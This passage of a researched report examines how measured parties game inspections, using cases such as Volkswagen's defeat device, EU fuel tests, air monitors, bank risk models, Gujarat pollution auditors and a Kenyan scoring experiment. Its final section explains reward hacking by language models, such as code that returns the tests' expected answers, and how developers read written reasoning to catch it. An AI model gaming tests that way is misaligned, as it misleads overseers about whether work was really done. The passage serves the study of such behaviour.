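| Kentucky fourth-grade maths | NAEP | 28% at most |
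| New York's adjusted bypass death rate | Actual death rate | About half at most |
| Adjusted Medicare readmissions | The same rate corrected for coding | About half at most, possibly none |
| Long waits for surgery in England | Comparison with Scotland | Uncertain, but a real fall |

The weakest results come from measures that schools or hospitals could improve through their own paperwork. A hospital's expected deaths and readmissions are calculated partly from the diagnoses it records, so better or more generous recording changes the result even if everyone is honest. Scores on a familiar test have a similar weakness, because teachers know which questions are likely to appear. Waiting times for operations are harder to fake on a large scale, because patients know how long they waited and a hospital usually has to operate to end the wait.

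It also mattered whether people knew how to improve the performance being measured. English hospital managers could shorten waits by scheduling more operations, while the health service's budget was growing quickly. American schools could teach more maths and had extra money to do it. They apparently did not know how to improve reading in the same way, and the same law and penalties produced no measurable gain in reading.

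Case selection occurred where patients or pupils could be left out of the figures. A surgeon's published rate omitted anyone she declined to treat, and Chicago's results omitted some children in special education. Pass marks and time limits led staff to focus on those closest to the threshold, such as pupils just below a reading standard or patients approaching the four-hour limit. This may have helped patients in England, because almost all of them would eventually reach the limit, but a child in Chicago could remain far below the standard without lowering the school's result.

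## Natural experiments and case records in emissions testing and bank risk models

Car regulators and bank supervisors inspect software and predictive models built by firms that know how the inspection works. Their experience is more relevant to algorithm audits than that of schools and hospitals, which are only loosely comparable because teachers and surgeons produce their results themselves. Researchers also have good independent measures for both cars and banks, such as the fuel drivers buy and the loans borrowers fail to repay.

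### Volkswagen's engine software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Before a car goes on sale, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and measures the exhaust. Regulators publish the pattern so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but manufacturers then also know exactly what to prepare for. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested and switched off some emission controls in ordinary driving, so some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

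*How They Did It*, a 2017 study of the software by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains why a manufacturer might be tempted to use it. Feeding exhaust gas back into a diesel engine reduces nitrogen oxides but creates more soot, which clogs the filter. According to a legal complaint cited in the study, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required 120,000.

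They also wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software for similar code and found a potential "defeat device", the legal term for such a feature, in 406 of them. Many versions belonged to the same car models, so these figures don't give the share of cars affected. The researchers found a different device in the Fiat 500X, along with strong evidence that the supplier Bosch wrote the code for both companies and that the companies then enabled it.

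A laboratory that repeats the official test will almost never discover a defeat device. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's device. Researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars fitted with portable instruments and found that two Volkswagen models emitted far more pollution on the road than the law allowed.

Searching the code worked because engineers had written the feature as explicit instructions, and technical documents describing them had leaked to car enthusiasts. A trained AI model usually contains no such instructions, so its auditor would rely more on a sample of decisions from everyday use, the equivalent of a road test.

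### Official and actual fuel consumption

Carmakers could also improve their results without hidden software. In the EU's old fuel-consumption test, they paid the laboratories, and the rules did not expressly forbid submitting a modified car. They taped over the test car's seams, removed its side mirrors and over-inflated its tyres. The EU has since replaced this test.

Until 2007, no European policy depended directly on the official figures, although buyers saw them on labels. The EU then announced a limit on each carmaker's average carbon emissions, as measured by the test, and several countries began to tax cars on the same basis. If carmakers had changed nothing, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

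Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official figures with the fuel that about 266,000 Dutch drivers bought between 2004 and 2015. The drivers paid with a company fuel card and entered their mileage at the pump. The researchers calculated

performance gap = (actual consumption − official consumption) / official consumption

If a car officially uses 4 litres per 100 kilometres but actually uses 6, the gap is 50%.

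The gap between official and actual fuel consumption was about 12% for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55% for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres to less than 4 between the 2006 and 2014 models, while actual consumption fell only from 6.5 litres to 5.9 between the 2008 and 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false. The gap grew for all ten carmakers with the most data.

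The EU rule applied to all carmakers at once, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison and relies on timing and on ruling out other causes. The gap still grew when the researchers compared versions of the same model and adjusted for season, fuel type and distance driven. Company-car drivers may use more fuel than other people, but that would explain a large gap better than a growing one.

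The gap grew by similar amounts for most cars, so the labels probably still ranked cars about as well as before. A buyer could still use them to find the more economical of two cars, but not to predict her fuel bill.

### Who gained from the false figures

Reynaert and Sallee also simulated the Dutch car market to find out who benefits when carmakers manipulate the test. In their main case, the rule requires a 5% cut in average official consumption, carmakers achieve all of it through manipulation, and buyers believe the figures.

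| Effect of manipulation on buyers, per household | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a car on false information | −€17 | −€17 |
| Change in prices | −€7 | +€232 |
| Total | −€24 | +€215 |

Without the rule, manipulation makes cars look better than they are, and carmakers charge more for them. With the rule, manipulation also spares carmakers the cost of complying. In the simulation, honest carmakers comply by changing prices to steer buyers towards efficient cars, which raises the median price by €1,860. Buyers who are fooled are therefore still better off than they would be if carmakers complied honestly.

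These figures leave out the harm from carbon emissions. Manipulation cancels the 5% cut and leads people to buy more cars and somewhat less fuel-efficient ones. Extrapolating from the Dutch data to all of Europe, Reynaert and Sallee value the gap between apparent and actual emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, at $40 per ton of carbon. Most of that cost falls on future generations and people outside Europe.

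Buyers gain from manipulation only if honest compliance is expensive. If carmakers can instead fit fuel-saving technology for less than buyers would pay for it, manipulation costs buyers €375 per household because they miss out on that technology.

The simulated profits may also explain why the practice spread to the whole industry. Under the rule, a carmaker that manipulates the test while its rivals are honest increases its profit by 38%, and one that stays honest while its rivals cheat loses 16%. Without the rule, the gain is 20% and the loss is 10%. An employer or lender that reports honest audit figures could face similar pressure to manipulate them if its rivals' figures look better and customers or regulators compare them.

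### Clean air on inspection days

Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA judges whether each county's air meets national limits for fine particles. Many monitoring stations sample the air only once every six days to save money, and the EPA publishes the sampling dates a year in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to measure daily pollution around stations that sampled the air once every six days. Nothing else in the economy or the weather follows a six-day cycle, so any regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days is probably a response to the schedule. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap around stations that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared when a six-day station closed.

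The difference was much larger than average, at more than 7%, when a county's recent pollution was close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. If pollution is 100 on unmonitored days and 93 on monitored ones, the official average is 93 while the true average is 98.8. A county slightly over the limit could therefore pass if it kept this up for much of the period that the EPA averages over.

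Local governments seem to have been involved. They can lose federal highway money if their air is too dirty for too long, and on days when a station was sampling, they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less. Large differences were also more common in counties with many wood product makers, which often run below full capacity and so could adjust more easily than some other industries.

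When a station closed, pollution rose on the days it had monitored and did not fall on other days. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitored days rather than shifting pollution to unmonitored ones. The cutbacks made the official figures misleading, but they also gave people slightly cleaner air one day in six.

The EPA could prevent this by sampling every day. According to its 1993 figures, daily sampling costs about $41,000 a year per station instead of $21,000, or $12 million more for the roughly 600 stations on the six-day schedule. Random dates would also work but are harder to organise. AI auditors have an easier task because they can query software at any time without visiting a site.

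### Automated monitors in China

In China, the local officials who ran the monitors were judged partly on air quality. Zou cites *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) as evidence that local governments had obscured how polluted their air was. After declaring a "war on pollution" in 2013, the central government installed automated monitors in nearly every city, which made it harder to alter the readings afterwards.

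The monitors improved the data. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) found that they also led officials to take more action against local polluters and to target it better, and that overall pollution fell.

But officials could still interfere with the air around a monitor. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the equipment, sometimes taking it out when the readings became suspiciously low. So in 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and assigned them to six private firms, which it paid directly.

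*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then began to give other business to the firms that monitored them. The probability that a city had awarded a contract to its assigned firm was 12.5% before the change and rose by 16.6 percentage points afterwards. The increase occurred only where the city's leader was young enough to be promoted.

After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell, but satellites detected no change. Officials also took less action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms 30 to 45 kilometres away. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion in these cities undid between 65% and 130% of what the handover had achieved. The size of the effect is uncertain because satellite measurements are less precise than a good ground station and cities chose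 when to sign contracts. But a real improvement in air quality would probably not have come with weaker enforcement near the stations.

Central payment alone did not make the monitor independent, because the city could still offer it other work. An AI auditor that also sells consulting to the firms it audits has a similar conflict. Researchers have tested this kind of conflict directly with paid pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

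### How a bank's model sets its capital

Banks must finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The first international agreement on capital, Basel I of 1988, required a bank to hold €8 of it for every €100 lent to a company, however risky the company was. The rule was easy to check, but it gave banks a reason to prefer risky borrowers, who pay more interest.

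Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to meet its obligations within a year. A formula converts it into a risk weight, and the bank needs capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by the weight. With the formula's standard values, a probability of 0.38% gives a weight of 65%, so the bank needs about €5.20 per €100 of unsecured lending. If the true probability is 0.49%, it should hold about €5.85.

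The bank therefore saves capital whenever its model underestimates risk. Supervisors knew this and approved each model separately. A bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and had to check the model's predictions against actual defaults every year. New York's hiring tools receive much less scrutiny.

### Reported risk and actual defaults in Germany

Only 45 of about 1,600 German banks adopted the new approach, and they moved their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved the models. For several years, each of these banks reported a probability of default for all its corporate borrowers, but the estimate affected its capital only for loans that had already moved. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this difference to compare the two kinds of loan at these banks from 2008 to 2012.

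| Average | Estimate sets the capital | Estimate does not set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks reported less risk on loans where their risk estimates affected capital requirements, although those loans defaulted more often. They also charged more interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the borrowers were riskier. Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

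The loans in the two columns went to different companies, so Behn and colleagues also examined companies that had borrowed from two of these banks. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one bank's estimate determined its capital. That estimate was 22–29% lower. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities for the same company.

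The next table divides the loans for which the estimate counted into four equal groups by the risk banks reported. Capital is shown per €100 of unsecured lending.

| Reported risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported risk | Capital based on reported risk | Capital based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
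| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

A small cut in the estimate saves the most capital in the lowest quarter of estimates, so banks had the most to gain there. On this basis, Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for this lending, an increase of 76% over what the rules required.

Part of the pattern would appear even if every bank were honest. Any group chosen for its low estimates will include companies whose risk a bank underestimated by accident, so the group will tend to default more often than estimated. By the same reasoning, companies in the highest quarter of estimates should have defaulted less often than reported, but they defaulted more often. Honest error can therefore explain some of the €34.7 billion but not the general underestimate. The financial crisis cannot explain the general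 underestimate either, because the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

### How the estimates became too low

Behn and colleagues found the problem mainly in new lending, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's estimate for it did not change significantly. But by 2010, the underestimate was about 1 percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it.

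One possible reason is that banks stopped recording bad news that only a loan officer would know, such as doubts about a company's managers. A supervisor who checked the model would find nothing wrong with it, because the distortion was in the information staff entered.

Low estimates could also arise without bad faith. Suppose three banks estimate a company's probability of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true figure is 2%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and will probably win the business. The official register then records 1%. If this happens repeatedly, the recorded estimates will be too low even though the three banks are right on average. However, this does not explain why banks charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer.

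The models that counted towards capital requirements were also slightly better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not, perhaps because supervisors approved the best models first. As with the fuel labels, the ranking stayed informative even though the estimated level of risk became misleading. Capital requirements depend on that level, so better ranking did not make the banks safer.

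Supervisors had good reasons for missing the problem. They checked one model at a time and did not see interest rates. If a model predicts that 0.38% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the supervisor expects 38 defaults. If the true probability is 0.49%, there will be about 49, but that many would occur by chance in about one year out of 20 even if the model were accurate. Most portfolios contain far fewer borrowers, which makes a biased model even harder to identify. Behn and colleagues could detect the bias because they had nearly 240,000 yearly observations of such loans from all 45 banks.

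The reform also led banks that used their own models to increase their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. Some companies probably benefited, but lending grew most among borrowers with low reported risk, whose risk estimates were least reliable. Behn and colleagues do not try to weigh the extra credit against the greater danger of bank failures.

### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

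In the United States, large companies often borrow from a group of banks that share one loan. Each bank estimates the company's probability of default, so researchers can compare the estimates without waiting for a default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013, with estimates from 15 banks. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

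One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was 1 percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 points lower. Over a whole portfolio, the estimates of a weakly and a strongly capitalised bank could differ by a percentage point, enough to change the capital required by about a third.

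The relationship between a bank's capital and its risk estimates also held within individual banks over time, so permanent differences in optimism or willingness to take risks cannot explain it. It was weaker for companies listed on the stock market, where public information leaves a bank less freedom to choose its estimate. The estimates of banks with little capital also did less to explain the interest those banks charged, which suggests that they set prices using information they left out of their reports.

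The median estimate can itself be wrong, and several of these banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. Some disagreement is also honest. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes differences between banks' estimates partly to their credit models and private information, and partly to their incentives.

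Plosser and Santos found the strongest effect of low capital among risky borrowers, whereas the German banks understated risk most for safe ones. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Plosser and Santos measured differences in percentage points, and a cut from 4% to 3% is large by that measure. In Germany, reporting 0.06% instead of 0.53% was a smaller difference in points but a much larger one in proportion.

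### The floor under model-based capital

Regulators responded by giving banks less freedom. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. In the same year, the international committee that sets the Basel rules agreed to raise the minimum probability of default that a bank may use, specify in more detail how banks must make their estimates, and introduce an "output floor". The floor stops a bank's total risk-weighted lending from falling below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give.

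Suppose a bank has lent €100 billion to companies. The standard rules give every loan a weight of 100%, so it needs €8 billion of capital. If its models give an average weight of 40%, it needs €3.2 billion, but the full floor raises this to €5.8 billion. Reducing its estimates further would not lower that requirement.

When Behn and colleagues wrote in 2021, the major jurisdictions had not yet put these reforms into effect, and banks were lobbying hard against them. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the floor started at 50% in 2025, rises to 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. At the 2026 level, the bank in the example needs €4.4 billion.

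The floor limits the reward for understating risk, but it equally limits the reward for lending to safe companies. Basel I had the same weakness. The floor might also have missed much of the understatement at German banks. The average risk weight was 49% on loans whose weights depended on the banks' own estimates, about 80% of the 61.6% average on their other loans. If the standard rules would have given both groups similar weights, a floor of 72.5% of the standard weights would not have affected the average bank.

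The EU also made a concession that depends on the same estimates. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may use a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% for a company without a credit rating if the bank itself puts the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less. The German banks had understated risk most for these borrowers.

### How far the comparison with audited AI models goes

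A bank's risk model and a lender's credit-scoring algorithm can be nearly the same, since both predict who will fail to repay. The German evidence therefore applies quite directly to rules that require lenders to report how accurate or risky their models are. The interest rates banks charged showed how risky they really thought a borrower was, which suggests that regulators can check what a firm reports about its model against what the firm does when its own money is at stake.

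The comparison is weaker for fairness audits and explanations. A bank that reported too little risk saved money on every loan, but an employer gets no such direct reward for distorting a New York audit, which has no pass mark. The false share of the official fuel savings and the size of the German shortfall therefore cannot be used to estimate how much firms distort their bias audits.

Distortion of an AI audit could also be harder to detect. A driver knows how much fuel she bought, and a bank learns within a year which of its borrowers have defaulted. But an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and no instrument can measure whether an explanation gave the real reason for a decision. Bank supervisors overlooked a large bias for years even though they could inspect the models on site and refuse to approve them, and most auditors of algorithms have much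 less access.

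## Field experiments on auditors and on people who know the scoring rule

Many laws on algorithms rely on an outside auditor, whom the audited firm usually chooses and pays. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, researchers changed that arrangement for a random half of the polluting plants in two regions. In Kenya, another team told a random selection of people exactly how an algorithm would score them, to see whether they would exploit it. Both experiments assigned groups at random, so their comparisons isolate cause and effect better than those involving banks, carmakers or hospitals.

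### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year since 1996. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for an inaccurate report, and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid its auditor, so it could hire a different one if it disliked the readings.

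Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

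The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of being paid by the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
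- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particles from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, and 7% were over it. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who doesn't want to pay for measurements can write down a figure just under the limit whether the plant is clean or dirty.

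The next table covers all the pollutants. Its percentages come from adding up the effects that Duflo and colleagues estimated.

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Repeated readings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% |
| Reformed | 66.9% | 61.5% |

The reform reduced the gap between the two columns by about 80%, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4. Someone who saw only the auditors' reports would have thought compliance was much worse at the reformed plants, when it was probably slightly better.

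Plants knew when the auditors would visit but not when the colleges would, so some of the original gap could have come from plants cleaning up for the auditor's visit. This cannot explain most of the gap, because auditors in the reformed system also arranged their visits in advance.

The reform changed how individual firms reported, rather than attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the reformed system.

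Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because every reformed plant got all of them. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat visits, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and if plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. But accuracy pay started at all of these plants at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

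### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

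The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The threat was real, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial.

### What the trial suggests for audits of algorithms

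Employers in New York City choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools, and large online platforms pay for their own audits under the Digital Services Act. The Gujarat results give good reason to distrust such arrangements, even when the auditors are qualified and risk disqualification. They also suggest that legislators could get much better reports from the same auditors by changing who assigns and pays them and by checking some of their work.

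Repeating an audit should be cheaper for software than for a chimney. A second auditor could recalculate an impact ratio from the same records in an afternoon. But if the employer chose favorable records, both auditors would calculate the same favorable ratio. The colleges in Gujarat took their own samples at the plant. Similarly, the second auditor of a hiring tool could draw a fresh sample of applicants from the employer's system.

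Accurate reports might also have less effect in New York than in Gujarat, because the city's law sets no pass mark. About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, and the Gujarat reform did not significantly change that share in either year. Some of these plants had closed or were not covered by the audit requirement, but others took the risk of not complying.

Two years may also be too short for plants to find a way around the new system. After China's central government took over paying pollution monitors, cities began giving the monitors other business, and plants in Gujarat might eventually have tried something similar.

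### The argument over gaming by the people scored

If an explanation mandate requires a lender to tell decision subjects, the people its algorithm scores, how the scoring works, they may change whatever it measures without becoming better borrowers. Goodhart's law would then apply to the algorithm's inputs instead of the firm's reports. This already happens to some extent without a mandate. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed the hope of a larger loan among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile-money account.

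Firms and governments often cite gaming as a reason for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that they exaggerate the danger. Gaming is harmful only if the algorithm relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the firm wants to know, people can alter that stand-in without too much effort or expense, and the result is a worse decision. Applicants can rarely hack into the data, so they usually have to change the behaviour that the data record. A borrower cannot quickly acquire a ten-year credit history. She can pay off her debts, but that makes her a safer borrower. A borrower wrongly rated as risky may also use what she learns about the algorithm to get a loan that she should have had anyway. And if a model combines hundreds of inputs, she may not be able to work out what to change even if she knows what they are.

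Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add that a firm may use the threat of gaming as an excuse for secrecy. Secrecy can hide a biased or careless model and spare the firm the expense of finding inputs that are harder to game. Cofone and Strandburg propose that a firm should have to justify its secrecy if its model is less accurate for some social groups or makes one kind of error much more often than the other. For example, rejecting too many good borrowers may cost a lender little but do considerable harm to the public.

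Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, is more worried about gaming. Writing in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), he names three conditions that together make it risky to reveal a decision rule to the people it governs:

- They have a strong incentive to game it.
- They have the technical ability to work out how the inputs affect the result.
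- What the algorithm measures differs from the outcome it is meant to achieve.

Talbert thinks credit scores and search rankings meet all three, and industries now sell advice on improving them. In such cases he would give the details to regulators, auditors and approved researchers, who could study them in secure facilities like those the US Census Bureau runs for confidential data. The people scored would learn that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and they could challenge the result.

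The two sides are closer than they appear, since Cofone and Strandburg also suggest publishing a model's error rates while showing its code only to regulators. But Talbert's conditions leave out how hard it is to change an input, which is central to Cofone and Strandburg's argument. A borrower may badly want a loan and know exactly how the length of her credit history counts, and that length may poorly predict whether she will repay. All three conditions then hold, but she still cannot lengthen her history.

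Disclosure to regulators also works only if the regulators can use what they receive, as Talbert acknowledges. Gujarat's regulator received audit reports for years but did little with them because it did not believe them. New York City's department overlooked most of the potential problems in the hiring audits it examined. Confidential disclosure does not help a rejected applicant who needs to know which entry in her file to dispute.

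### A scoring rule for phone users in Kenya

At the time of the Kenyan experiment, about 27% of the country's adults had a loan from a digital lender. These lenders score applicants partly on how they use their phones, which makes gaming a practical problem. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead estimated a characteristic such as income or intelligence and paid more to people who seemed to have more of it. Participants received 100 shillings (about $1) each week for uploading their data, plus 50 to 1,000 shillings depending on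 the week's task. The payouts averaged $3 to $4, not far below the typical digital loan of $4.80, and participants did not have to repay them.

In some weeks the researchers offered no reward, and in others they paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. They used the difference to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Sending more texts was easy, receiving more calls was harder, and changing how much the number of texts varied from day to day was harder still. People at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

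In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers gave some participants only this information. Others also saw the exact formula and a calculator with sliders that showed how much different numbers of calls and texts would earn. The appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) gives an example formula that starts at 200 shillings, subtracts 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts, and adds 5 for every 10 calls made.

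### Designing a rule that expects gaming

The researchers compared two ways of building the formula. The standard method chooses the inputs that best predict income when no one has a reason to change them. The robust method also takes into account how people will respond. It assumes that changing a behaviour by Δ units costs a person (c/2)Δ², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If the formula pays β per unit, the person keeps going until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at

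Δ = β / c

Under the standard formula, each text reduces the payment by 0.395 shillings. The estimated c for texts is 0.035, so a typical person should send about 11 fewer a week. Each call adds 0.625 shillings, but the estimated c for calls is 0.48, so she should make only about one more a week.

If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the lender could lower every payment by the same amount and lose no accuracy. The formula loses accuracy because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. Someone who finds it twice as easy to cut back will send 23 fewer texts, and the formula will pay him extra for that ability, whatever his income. The robust formula therefore puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to change.

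| Change in payment, in shillings | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each evening text sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |

Gaming can sometimes make a formula more accurate. If people with high incomes were best at changing their phone use, those changes would help identify them. Cofone and Strandburg cite theoretical work which finds that disclosure can improve a model's predictions even when people game it.

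Many firms instead keep the formula secret and retrain the model when it stops working. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with an input that predicted well but was easy to manipulate. The retrained model never stopped switching between relying heavily on that input and almost ignoring it. Its squared error in use was always more than 100 times that of the robust model. The researchers chose the simulation's parameters to show how badly retraining can fail, so the result does not predict how large the difference would be in practice.

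### What disclosure cost in accuracy

Participants who saw the formula for income made about 14 more calls a week and sent about 17 fewer texts than people in ordinary weeks. The formula rewarded both changes, but either could be due to chance. Participants who knew only the goal tended to make fewer calls and send more texts. Across all the formulas, 75% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 39% when they did not. Even when people saw the formula, only about one estimate in six was both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant.

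The next table shows the typical error across all characteristics, meaning the difference between what the researchers paid people using the formula and what they would have paid using each person's true characteristic.

| Formula | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard formula's error by 23%. The disclosed robust formula's error was 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard formula, so it recovered 59% of the loss (95% interval about 22% to 96%). *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the same study, reported a remaining loss of about 8%. On ordinary, ungamed behaviour, the robust formula's error was about 2% higher than the standard formula's.

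People gamed the standard formula much less effectively than the researchers' model had predicted. The model implied an error of $7.78 after disclosure, about twice the error without gaming. This supports Cofone and Strandburg's view that people overestimate the danger of gaming. The support is stronger because the researchers had used focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour and had discussed such methods with participants when they joined.

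But a loss of 9% may be serious for a formula that predicts so little. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so paying everyone the same amount would have been only 1% or 2% less accurate than using the formula when nobody was gaming it. If the other characteristics were equally hard to predict, even the robust formula did worse than a flat payment once people knew it.

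### How far the results apply to explanation mandates

The participants learned much more than the law usually requires. They had an exact formula with at most three inputs and a calculator to go with it, whereas a rejected American borrower gets a few reasons and no weights. The 23% figure may therefore overstate the loss from such notices. It may also understate it, because each task lasted only a week, while real borrowers have years to experiment, compare notes and pay for advice, and some of them are professional fraudsters.

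The experiment also left out the useful responses that Cofone and Strandburg describe. Making more phone calls does not raise anyone's income, so every change that participants made to earn more was gaming. If a lender discloses that it counts missed payments, some borrowers will start paying on time. A study of real loans would have to follow borrowers to find out whether those who improved their scores also repaid more often.

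A regulator could still use the method to test a firm's excuse for secrecy. If a lender refuses to explain its model because people might game it, the regulator could require it to estimate how easily people can change each input and disclose the inputs that are hard to change. The lender might not need a large experiment. Björkegren and colleagues also surveyed people about how hard various behaviours would be to change. According to their model, a formula for income based on these answers would have achieved about four fifths of the robust formula's improvement. The same approach gave no improvement for intelligence, and they did not try either formula on participants.

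A lender that used the robust method would rely more on facts that its customers cannot easily change. It could then explain its decisions with less fear that customers would game its scoring, but the explanations would include less that rejected applicants could act on.

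## Developers' own evidence on language models whose reasoning and test scores are inspected

The companies that build large language models face inspection, but the pressure on them comes mostly from training and competition, not law. During training, a scoring program rewards or penalises a model's output thousands of times. After release, customers compare the model's rank with those of its rivals. This evidence therefore bears on legal mandates mainly by analogy. A model in training adjusts to every score automatically, whereas a firm facing a new law must decide how to respond.

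The analogy is closest for safety reports, because some laws now require them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and document the results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model.

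### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If a user asks it to fix a program, it may write that one function fails on empty lists, try a correction and check the result. Developers read these steps as a kind of explanation, although the model also does much computation that it never writes down.

The reasoning steps are particularly useful for spotting shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a model gets full marks in training if its code passes ten tests. Code that merely returns the ten expected answers earns the same marks as code that works, and a reviewer may notice the shortcut only because the reasoning mentions the plan.

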